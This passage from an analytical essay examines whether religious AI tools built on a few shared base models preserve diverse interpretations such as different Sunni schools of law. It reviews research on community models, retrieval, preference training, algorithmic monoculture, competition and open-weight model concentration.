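| After the Shafi'i comment | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| Average with equal weights | 35% | 36% | 29% |
| Average with weights of 80%, 15% and 5% | 74% | 20% | 6% |

In the last row, the Shafi'i ruling that touch always breaks wudu gets 0.80 × 2% + 0.15 × 5% + 0.05 × 80%, or about 6%. If the tool always gave the most likely answer, nobody would see this ruling, even with equal weights. If it picked answers at random in proportion to their percentages, 29 users in 100 would see the ruling with equal weights and about 6 in 100 with unequal ones. For every user to see it, the tool would have to display all three answers. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) similarly warns that an interface can reduce a system's varied output to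 a single voice.

Averaging also hides disagreement within a school. In the last row, "only with desire" gets 20%. A minority of Shafi'is hold this view too, but the Shafi'i comment contributes less than one percentage point of that figure, and a reader would probably attribute the whole 20% to Malikis.

Feng and colleagues suggest weighting communities by population, for example by the numbers of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents. Population weights make sense for predicting survey results, but the four Sunni schools have equal standing, which is an argument for equal weights.

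### What reached the final answer

Feng and colleagues tested six large models on six tasks and reported gains on all of them. One task measured the share of values relevant to a situation that appeared in the model's summary. Compared with the best alternative method, adding community models raised this share by 28% for one of the two main models and by 50% for the other. But with ChatGPT as the large model, the summaries still covered only 29% of the values. Adding models for the cultures of different continents raised this to 38%.

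The gains were larger on subjects the community models had been trained on. In another task, ChatGPT had to pick the most common survey answer among Americans with a given characteristic. For political parties, it was right 54.0% of the time with the community models, compared with 48.5% with the best alternative. For religious groups, accuracy rose only from 54.6% to 55.9%. Training a community model on political news apparently does little to help it represent the views of Baptists or Catholics.

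The averaged probabilities came closer to real survey results from several countries. The distance fell by 26% for the United States but by only 9% for Nigeria. Adding a community model for Africa or Asia reduced the distance for countries on that continent by a further 5–7%, without any change to the large model. This is the most encouraging result for communities that general-purpose models represent poorly. However, one model for all of Asia is very coarse, since it would have to represent both Saudi Arabia and Japan.

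On average, only 51% of the community models' comments were reflected anywhere in the large models' final summaries, so about three of the six comments would be left out. In addition, 34% of the sentences in the summaries contained material that no community model had supplied. Feng and colleagues consider the large models generally faithful and suggest that this material can fill in missing perspectives. But it could also be as unreliable as Magisterium AI's unsourced explanation of why abbots had ordained monks.

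All six community models also started from the same model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Feng and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights. Most of the sandwich experiments did the same, and the base model's favourite images survived training. The community models may therefore give different answers about politics but share preferences that nobody chose for them. Feng and colleagues don't report comparing them with community models built on six different base models.

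### Later systems without community models

*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tested Modular Pluralism on questions about health, such as whether to refuse a vaccination. With ChatGPT as the large model, summaries made with the community models covered 18% of the relevant values. ChatGPT alone covered 27%, and 32% when the prompt asked it to include different views. That prompt covered more values than the community models did for the instruction-trained versions of all eight large models. Shetty and colleagues say that models without any special prompt always did better too, but their figures include exceptions such as Llama 3, which covered 19% alone and 25% with the community models.

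One test case was about a person with only one kidney donating it. ChatGPT's prompted answer mentioned cultural and religious beliefs, while the Modular Pluralism answer mainly recommended getting medical advice and considering one's own health. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Shetty and colleagues reused the political and cultural community models, which had no special training in medicine. Still, a Catholic or Hanafi community model could have the same problem with any question its texts rarely discuss.

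Several later systems don't use community models. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) has one model play different roles. *VISPA* (2026) changes a model's internal activity while the model writes, and on most models this matched the spread of human answers better than either role-playing or community models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several views, partly because running many models is slow and complicated.

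These methods are cheaper and may give better answers, but they reduce community control. A Hanafi seminary could own its community model, correct it, or withdraw it from a system that misrepresented it. It would have no such power over a company's model playing a Hanafi role. Sourati and colleagues reported that role-play can also produce an outsider's stereotype of the group.

Some evidence favours keeping specialised models. When Peter and colleagues asked 29 models for solutions to climate change, ClimateGPT, a model trained for such questions, kept more variety than the ordinary assistants. Asking assistants to brainstorm before answering helped less. They conclude that pluralism needs many specialised models instead of a few general ones. But ClimateGPT was the only specialised model they tested, and they don't report how it answered before its climate training. It also rarely suggested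 alternative economic systems, which base models suggested more often. A specialised model can therefore offer more variety overall and still neglect a particular minority view.

### How much retrieval helps

Retrieval gives a model a community's documents without adding a second model to comment on them. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared the variety of claims that 27 models made with and without retrieval. They chose 30 general topics, such as democracy, and 125 others, mostly historical events and public figures from 12 countries. They sent each model 200 differently worded requests per topic, split the answers into 70 million claims, and grouped those with the same meaning.

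The diversity measure, which ecologists also use for species, is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. If four groups are equally common, the score is 4. If one group makes up 97% of the claims and three others make up 1% each, the score is about 1.2. A model therefore gets little credit for a minority opinion it rarely produces, which is reasonable because few users would see it.

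Newer models generally scored higher than older ones, except in Alibaba's Qwen family. But the top 40 Google results for each topic contained a wider variety of claims than any model's answers. They scored 3,110, while GPT-5, the highest-scoring model, scored 2,621. Few people read 40 web pages on one subject, so this comparison shows what is available on the web more than what a typical reader learns.

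Retrieval raised the average model's diversity score by 70%, from about 940 to about 1,600. Smaller models produced more varied claims than larger ones, perhaps because large models memorise more. However, the measure doesn't check whether claims are true, so a model that made many different mistakes would look diverse. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that diversity has to be considered together with accuracy. This evidence alone isn't enough reason for a seminary to choose a small model over a large one.

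Retrieval helped most with general topics and with topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China. It also helped more where the web pages were more varied, with a correlation of 0.73. Wright and colleagues ran all their searches from the US. They also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five of the eight countries, and did not reflect the local-language articles significantly more for any of them.

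A library of only official rulings would presumably also help less than one that includes the arguments against them. Wright and colleagues add that retrieval could stop helping if language models end up writing much of what the search finds, as they may with translations of Buddhist texts.

### Varied sources with repetitive answers

Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026) found in *DIVERGE* that retrieving more varied passages for a model did not by itself make its answers to a question more varied, because each answer tended to use only the passages that supported the model's most confident conclusion.

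Wright and colleagues combined the answers to 200 requests and shuffled the retrieved passages, so the model had different material each time. Hu and colleagues compared several answers to the same question, which is closer to a chatbot user's experience. Retrieval can therefore add many claims to a tool's answers across all its users without showing any one user both sides of a dispute.

Hu and colleagues' own system writes an answer using retrieved passages and lists the viewpoints the answer covers. It then identifies a missing viewpoint, searches for evidence for it, and writes another answer from that viewpoint. The search ranks passages lower if they resemble ones already used. Compared with asking the model directly, repeating these steps roughly doubled the variety of answers, with little effect on their quality as rated by another language model.

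A Jewish or Islamic library could use this method to look for dissent instead of relying on a search to find it. Its weakness is that the model has to generate the missing viewpoint. It would probably generate Shammai's view after an answer about Hillel, because the two schools are often mentioned together. It is less likely to generate the view of an obscure commentator who is rarely cited outside one book. Asking the model to invent viewpoints could also lead it to search for opponents of a ruling that nobody disputes.

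### Why training needs varied examples

Communities can also change a model's default answers through preference training, in which their members choose the best of several answers the model has written. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that this fails if the answers are all alike.

Researchers first surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests from a set of 60 and chose among four answers to each. One was a Llama model's ordinary answer, and the researchers had selected the other three to differ in how secular or traditional they were and in whether they emphasised self-expression or security. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models, whose English answers were nearly all secular and favoured self-expression.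 Only 41% of the participants had preferences within the range the models covered.

When a model wrote four separate answers to the same request, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer. Zhang and colleagues then asked a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", and the share rose to 60%, even though the instruction did not mention religion or tradition.

This small change had a large effect on training. When the researchers fine-tuned models towards one set of values using ordinary answers, the models beat their original versions about half the time, roughly the rate expected by chance. Models trained on the deliberately varied answers won about 70–90% of the time. An AI judge chose the preferred answers and scored the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn a difference in values, but it doesn't show that real communities would be satisfied.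 Zhang and colleagues have since published a dataset made with varied answers, in which 3,603 people made 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English.

One model asked for varied answers was more useful for training than 21 different models asked in the usual way. This is the most important result for the hope that having many tools will preserve many interpretations.

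The same problem could affect a seminary that trains a model by having scholars choose among its answers. If the model gives a minority ruling 2% of the time, four separate answers have only an 8% chance (1 − 0.98⁴) of including it. In the other 92% of cases, scholars who favour that ruling could not choose it, so the seminary would have to write the missing answer or explicitly ask the model for it.

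It would also need finer distinctions than "traditional" and "secular". Zhang and colleagues give the example of a grieving user who might prefer an answer that affirms their faith over one that says healing takes time. A Catholic, a Sunni and a Sikh might all choose the religious answer, and a model trained on those choices would learn to mention faith to grieving users without learning what any of their religions teaches about death.

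### Stating a ruling and reasoning from it

A model succeeds at reproducing an opinion survey if it matches the percentages of people who gave each answer. A school of law also has methods for deciding cases that its books don't mention. A model might learn that Shafi'is say touch breaks wudu and Hanafis say it doesn't, and answer correctly whenever someone names the school, without learning those methods. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of this research, warns that a model can respond to a named perspective without representing it faithfully.

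A Shafi'i nurse might ask whether she must repeat wudu, the ritual washing before prayer, after examining a man while wearing gloves. The Shafi'i rule concerns skin touching skin, so her wudu is intact. A model that had only learned to connect "Shafi'i" with "touch breaks wudu" would get this wrong, although it would pass a test like FiqhQA on the basic ruling. The Maliki ruling would also depend on whether there was any desire. Researchers could test whether a model can apply each school's rule by using new cases in which a small change of fact reverses one school's ruling but not another's.

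Even a correct ruling may not show which rule the model followed. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models follow the decision policies of different organisations and found that, in one field, models reached similar accuracy even though they differed greatly in how well they followed a policy. The same could happen in Islamic law. Hanafis and Shafi'is would both tell the nurse that her wudu is intact, Hanafis because touch doesn't break it and Shafi'is because her gloves prevented skin contact. If she then asked about removing the gloves, the two schools would give her different answers.

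*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) tried to match the judgements of nine experts in language technology and IT, and found that giving a model their stated criteria and reasoning often helped less than expected. It suggests that experts rely partly on knowledge they find hard to put into words. The sample is small, and the finding may apply less to jurists, who have written down far more of their reasoning than most professionals. But jurists also learn from teachers when to apply a strict ruling and when a person's circumstances justify a lenient one, and only some of those decisions are recorded in books.

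## Whether many providers make for many interpretations

A hundred religious communities could each offer a chatbot that runs on the same company's model, so the number of tools can be much larger than the number of independent sources behind them. Economists have a similar problem when they measure competition, because a town with a hundred shops isn't very competitive if one chain makes most of the sales.

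### Counting base models

Suppose that of 100 tools, 50 use one base model, 30 use a second and 20 use a third. If someone picks a tool at random and then picks again from all 100, the chance of getting the same base model twice is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Dividing 1 by 0.38 gives the effective number of base models, about 2.6. The number would be 3 if the tools were divided equally among the three models and 1 if they all used the same model.

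This calculation leaves out the texts, prompts and training that communities add. It also treats different base models as unrelated, although experiments have found that they often give similar answers. Measuring how often two tools give the same answer would reduce both problems. Suppose two tools with the same base model agree on 90% of questions and two tools with different base models agree on 70%. A random pair then agrees on 0.38 × 90% + 0.62 × 70%, or about 78%, and the effective number of answers is 1/0.78, or about 1.3.

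With these invented rates, the effective number of answers would rise only to 1.4 if all 100 tools had their own base models. It would rise to 2.3 if the communities' texts and prompts instead reduced the rates of agreement to 50% and 40%. How communities adapt a model could therefore matter more than the number of base models. This depends on the real rates of agreement, which nobody appears to have measured for religious tools.

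Such measurements would also depend on which tools researchers compared. Jo and colleagues found with OpenAI's models that similarity is hard to detect when all the models compared are alike, so a study of only Catholic chatbots could miss what they all share.

### Shared data and shared models

In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues tested whether systems with shared components fail the same people. Their score was the rate at which every system fails the same person, divided by the rate expected if the failures were unrelated. For example, if three tools each got 10% of questions wrong and their errors were unrelated, all three would be wrong on 0.1% of questions. If all three were instead wrong on 2%, the score would be 20.

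In one experiment, researchers trained groups of models on credit or census records, using either the same people's records for every model in a group or separate samples from the same source. Sharing records generally made the models' failures coincide more often but hardly changed their average accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem.

Sharing a base model had mixed effects. In a test on photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than models built on a shared base did, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suspect that the models trained from scratch all learned the quirks of one photo collection. In a test on text, failures overlapped most when the shared model stayed fixed and only a final layer was trained. Fine-tuning the whole model reduced the overlap, and so did training only 0.08% of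 its parameters.

These were small classifiers from 2022, so the results are limited evidence about chatbots. But they suggest that tools with different base models can have the same gaps because they share texts. That gives some support to the warning in *IslamicLegalBench* about relying on a single source.

### When everyone uses the better adviser

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that people can each gain by using a more accurate algorithm and still end up worse off together. Their model concerns hiring. Suppose two firms each want to hire one of three applicants, one excellent and two equally poor. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the remaining applicant it ranks highest.

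Each firm can rely on its own evaluator or buy an algorithm's ranking. An evaluator ranks the excellent applicant first 50% of the time, second 30% and third 20%. The algorithm ranks her first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. It is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the two evaluators judge independently.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its first and second choices, so one of them gets the excellent applicant 80% of the time. If both use their own evaluators, the firm that chooses first finds her half the time. When it doesn't, the other firm hires her if its evaluator ranked her first (50%) or ranked her second behind the applicant who has just gone (half of 30%). The total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65, or 82.5%. Each firm's own chance of hiring her is:

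| | Other firm uses its evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 41.25% | 38% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 40% |

Each firm improves its chances by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both choose it, each firm's chance falls from 41.25% to 40%.

The losses in Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are also small. In one with three firms and four applicants, the average value of a hire falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. In another, with two firms, the loss is about 4%. They also describe conditions in which sharing does no harm or even helps. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that firms choosing selfishly achieve at least half of the best possible total if, roughly, the advice is more likely to put any two applicants in the right order than the wrong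 one. Without that assumption, the loss has no limit. A base model that had learned little Maliki law might be wrong about some Maliki rulings more often than right, and this guarantee would then not apply.

The analogy between hiring and interpretation fails in two ways. An applicant hired by one firm is unavailable to the other, but any number of mosques can follow the same ruling. The model also assumes the applicants have one true ranking, while Sunnis accept four schools of law whose rulings sometimes differ.

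An independent second look is still valuable in religious law. Two jurists who search different books may each find an opinion that the other missed, but if they ask the same model, they may both miss the same one. The jurist who saves time with a shared tool may also not be the person who needs the missing opinion. In the Mishnah's account, a lone opinion is worth recording because a later court may rely on it.

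### Whether competition rewards difference

Markets can also push towards variety. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, had language models play Scattergories, a game in which players name something in a category that starts with a given letter. Under the usual rules, an answer scores only if nobody else gives it, but in Raghavan's main version, players who gave the same answer shared the point.

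A player with no competitors did best with Llama 3.1, which gave a valid answer 92% of the time, compared with 68% for Phi-3.5. With more players, Phi-3.5 did better because it knew a wider range of valid answers, while Llama's less common answers were often wrong. Some players still used a weaker Llama model when they could choose between the two. Competition therefore increased variety, but players still varied their answers less than would have been best for the group.

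This supports the hope that a small religious tool can survive by serving people whom the large assistants serve badly. But Raghavan studied only markets in which providers do worse when they are similar. A Catholic tool competing with ChatGPT gains by sounding Catholic, but two Catholic tools may gain little by disagreeing with each other. Their users often want the Church's answer, and a developer whose tool gave a different one might lose them. So competition may increase diversity between traditions more than within them.

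Raghavan also found that changing the model altered the answers much more than rewording the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that one model asked for varied answers was more useful than 21 models asked in the usual way. These findings seem to conflict, probably because Raghavan's prompts all asked for the same thing in different words, while Zhang and colleagues explicitly asked for different values. A community can also ask for different values by naming a school of law in its prompt.

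### Assistants that learn from their writers

An assistant can also change how its users write, and then learn from that writing. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* models this with three kinds of assistant: a shared one that never changes, a shared one that learns from its users' writing, and a personalised one for each writer.

Suppose 90 preachers always use a standard phrase and 10 always use a regional one. With an assistant's help, each preacher eventually moves 60% of the way from their own habit to the assistant's. The fixed assistant uses the regional phrase half the time. The personalised assistants learn two-thirds from their own user and one-third from the whole group. In the long run, the preachers use the regional phrase this often:

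| Assistant | The 90 preachers | The 10 preachers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared and fixed | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| Shared and learning from everyone | 6% | 46% | 40 points |
| Personalised | 3% | 70% | 67 points |

Both shared assistants reduce the gap from 100 points to 40. Feedback from users doesn't narrow it further, but it moves the shared norm towards the majority, who write nine-tenths of the text the assistant learns from. The minority therefore gives up much more of its own usage. If every preacher fully adopted a fixed shared assistant's habit, the gap would disappear. Personalised assistants preserve more of the gap, but only to the extent that they learn from their own user rather than the group.

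The paper also explains why writers might conform too much. Each writer weighs the benefit of sounding clear and polished against the loss of their own style, but ignores how much other people value variety. Suppose conforming has a weight of 3, and keeping one's own style and standing out each have a weight of 1. Under the paper's formulas, each writer then moves two-thirds of the way to the norm, when moving halfway would be best for the group. A writer who refuses to conform is also worse off when others conform, because there is less variety.

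The model is about style rather than doctrine, and the paper tests it only in simulations. If something similar happens with interpretations, an assistant shared by a community's members could keep Hanafi writing distinct from Catholic writing while making Hanafis' interpretations more alike. If the tool also learned from its users, it would drift towards what most of them already thought.

In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) studied feedback in actual, though very small, language models. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a model and trained each copy on its share. The copies then wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among them for the next round of training. A single model was best at predicting real Wikipedia text at first but deteriorated quickly. Four models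 did best on average over ten rounds, and sixteen started badly but improved.

Separate models can therefore correct one another's errors over time, but each starts with less text. That initial disadvantage would be large for a community with few books. Hodel and West divided the text at random and measured only how well the models predicted Wikipedia, so their experiment doesn't show that minority opinions would survive.

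### The base models on offer in 2026

Seven of the projects that use outside base models to write answers or translations have disclosed their suppliers. Ansari and Fanar use Google's models, BuddhaBot-Plus uses OpenAI's, and Magisterium AI uses models from both companies. Sefaria's assistant uses Anthropic's models, and Dharmamitra uses Alibaba's. Dicta built its three Hebrew models on bases from Mistral, Nvidia and Alibaba. If each project counts once and is split equally among its suppliers, the effective number of suppliers is about 4.3.

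Builders who use open-weight models rely on fewer companies. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of which open models developers use, counts adapted versions uploaded to Hugging Face. Alibaba's Qwen models were the base for 1% of new adaptations in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. By then, Meta's share had fallen from a peak of 44% to 11%, and Google's was about 10%. These shares give an effective number of about 2 companies.

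Running totals change more slowly. Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face report that lists 151,448 adaptations of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models, and its figures imply about 58,000 of Meta's. Qwen accounts for 52% of the combined total, Google's models for 28% and Meta's for 20%, almost the same shares as in the example of 100 tools.

Scientists also often choose the same open-weight models, which matters because research groups built Dharmamitra, Dicta's models and Fanar. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) finds that among this year's scientific papers that used only one model family, Qwen accounted for half of the open-weight choices.

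The evidence on concentration is mixed. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that downloads of open models became much less concentrated from early 2024. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* may explain why the findings differ. Many more organisations released open models in 2025, so developers had more to choose from, but they increasingly adapted models from the same five: Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Google and DeepSeek.

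Some religious tools are built on Qwen, a Chinese model. China's government closely regulates religion, and its rules for generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values". Dharmamitra now uses Qwen for Tibetan texts, but nobody seems to have tested whether these policies affect what Qwen-based tools write about subjects such as Tibetan Buddhism.

### Licences and retirement

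A builder who downloads a model still has to follow its licence. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen3 models come with the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them, and neither company can later revoke it. Meta's licence for Llama also allows commercial use, but *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) notes that it requires users to give attribution and keep to a list of acceptable uses. Dharmamitra's earlier model and Fanar-27B are based on Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, whose terms require anyone who distributes an adapted version to pass on Google's restrictions.

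A community that downloads a model also needs hardware that can run it. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of models that write code, the largest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and Qwen3.8 has up to 2.4 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model of that size would take up 1.2 terabytes of memory, which is the capacity of 15 processors with 80 gigabytes each. A model with 7 billion parameters would need 3.5 gigabytes and could run on a laptop. A seminary could keep using the small model for decades but would probably have to rent access to the large one.

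When a company retires a rented model, its customers have to switch to another, usually within months. They keep their texts and prompt but may get different defaults, as with Ansari's changes of supplier. A company can also change a model's behaviour without retiring it, unless customers can choose a fixed version.

A community could check for such changes by putting the same questions to the old and new models before it switches, but a small test would miss many of them. Suppose the old model gave the Shafi'i ruling on 25% of questions that named no school, and the new one gave it on 35%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 330 questions for each model, so the 800 unscored questions in *IslamicMMLU* would be enough.

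### Models with published training data

Most companies that release a model's weights don't release the text they trained it on. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for OLMo 3, as *Beyond Passing Tests* notes. Two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released Apertus in 2025. It is also fully open, and its training data includes text in more than a thousand languages.

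If the training data were published, a Maliki seminary could search it for Maliki works and count how often they appear compared with Hanafi ones. If the model gave wrong Maliki rulings and the data contained hardly any Maliki law, the seminary would have good reason to add some. This partly answers Abiri and Towfigh, who argue that nobody can isolate a particular influence in a trained model. The seminary still couldn't trace an answer to a particular book, but it would know which books were missing from the training data.

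An open model like OLMo isn't independent of the others, because its builders also rely heavily on web text. In the experiments by Fortier and colleagues, OLMo 3 preferred the same metaphors as Qwen for time and for language. A community that chose OLMo would understand its base model better, but might not get very different answers from it.

### How many people community tools reach

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Magisterium AI claimed up to 100,000 users a month in 2025, and Ansari has about 290 conversations a day. Most of OpenAI's users may never ask about religion, but if one in a thousand asked one religious question a week, that would be 1.2 million questions, almost 600 times the number of weekly conversations on Ansari.

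Counting tools gives a poor idea of what people read. If 99% of religious questions went to one general assistant and 100 community tools shared the rest equally, the effective number of sources, weighted by questions, would be 1.02. Adding another hundred tools would hardly change that number unless they took users from the assistant.

An optimist would reply that a community doesn't need millions of users to keep an interpretation available. It can switch suppliers cheaply when a model gets worse or more expensive, and it can store an open-weight model that no company can withdraw. An old model will fall behind on new questions, but it can still search the same medieval manuals. People unhappy with a general assistant's answer can then ask the community's tool, if they know it exists.

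A tool can also reach people who never use it. Suppose one in twenty of Ansari's conversations helped an imam write a sermon for 200 people. About 2,900 people a day would then hear something from Ansari, ten times the number of daily conversations. Usage figures could therefore understate how much a tool used mainly by clergy influences a community.

However, clergy can also use ChatGPT, and there seem to be no figures on how many choose a community tool instead. A community tool can also reduce variety when one of its answers reaches many people. If Ansari gives an imam only the Shafi'i ruling on the funeral prayer and he repeats it to a congregation of 200, they hear one side of the dispute from someone they trust. With both rulings and their sources, he could tell them which one his school follows and why others disagree.
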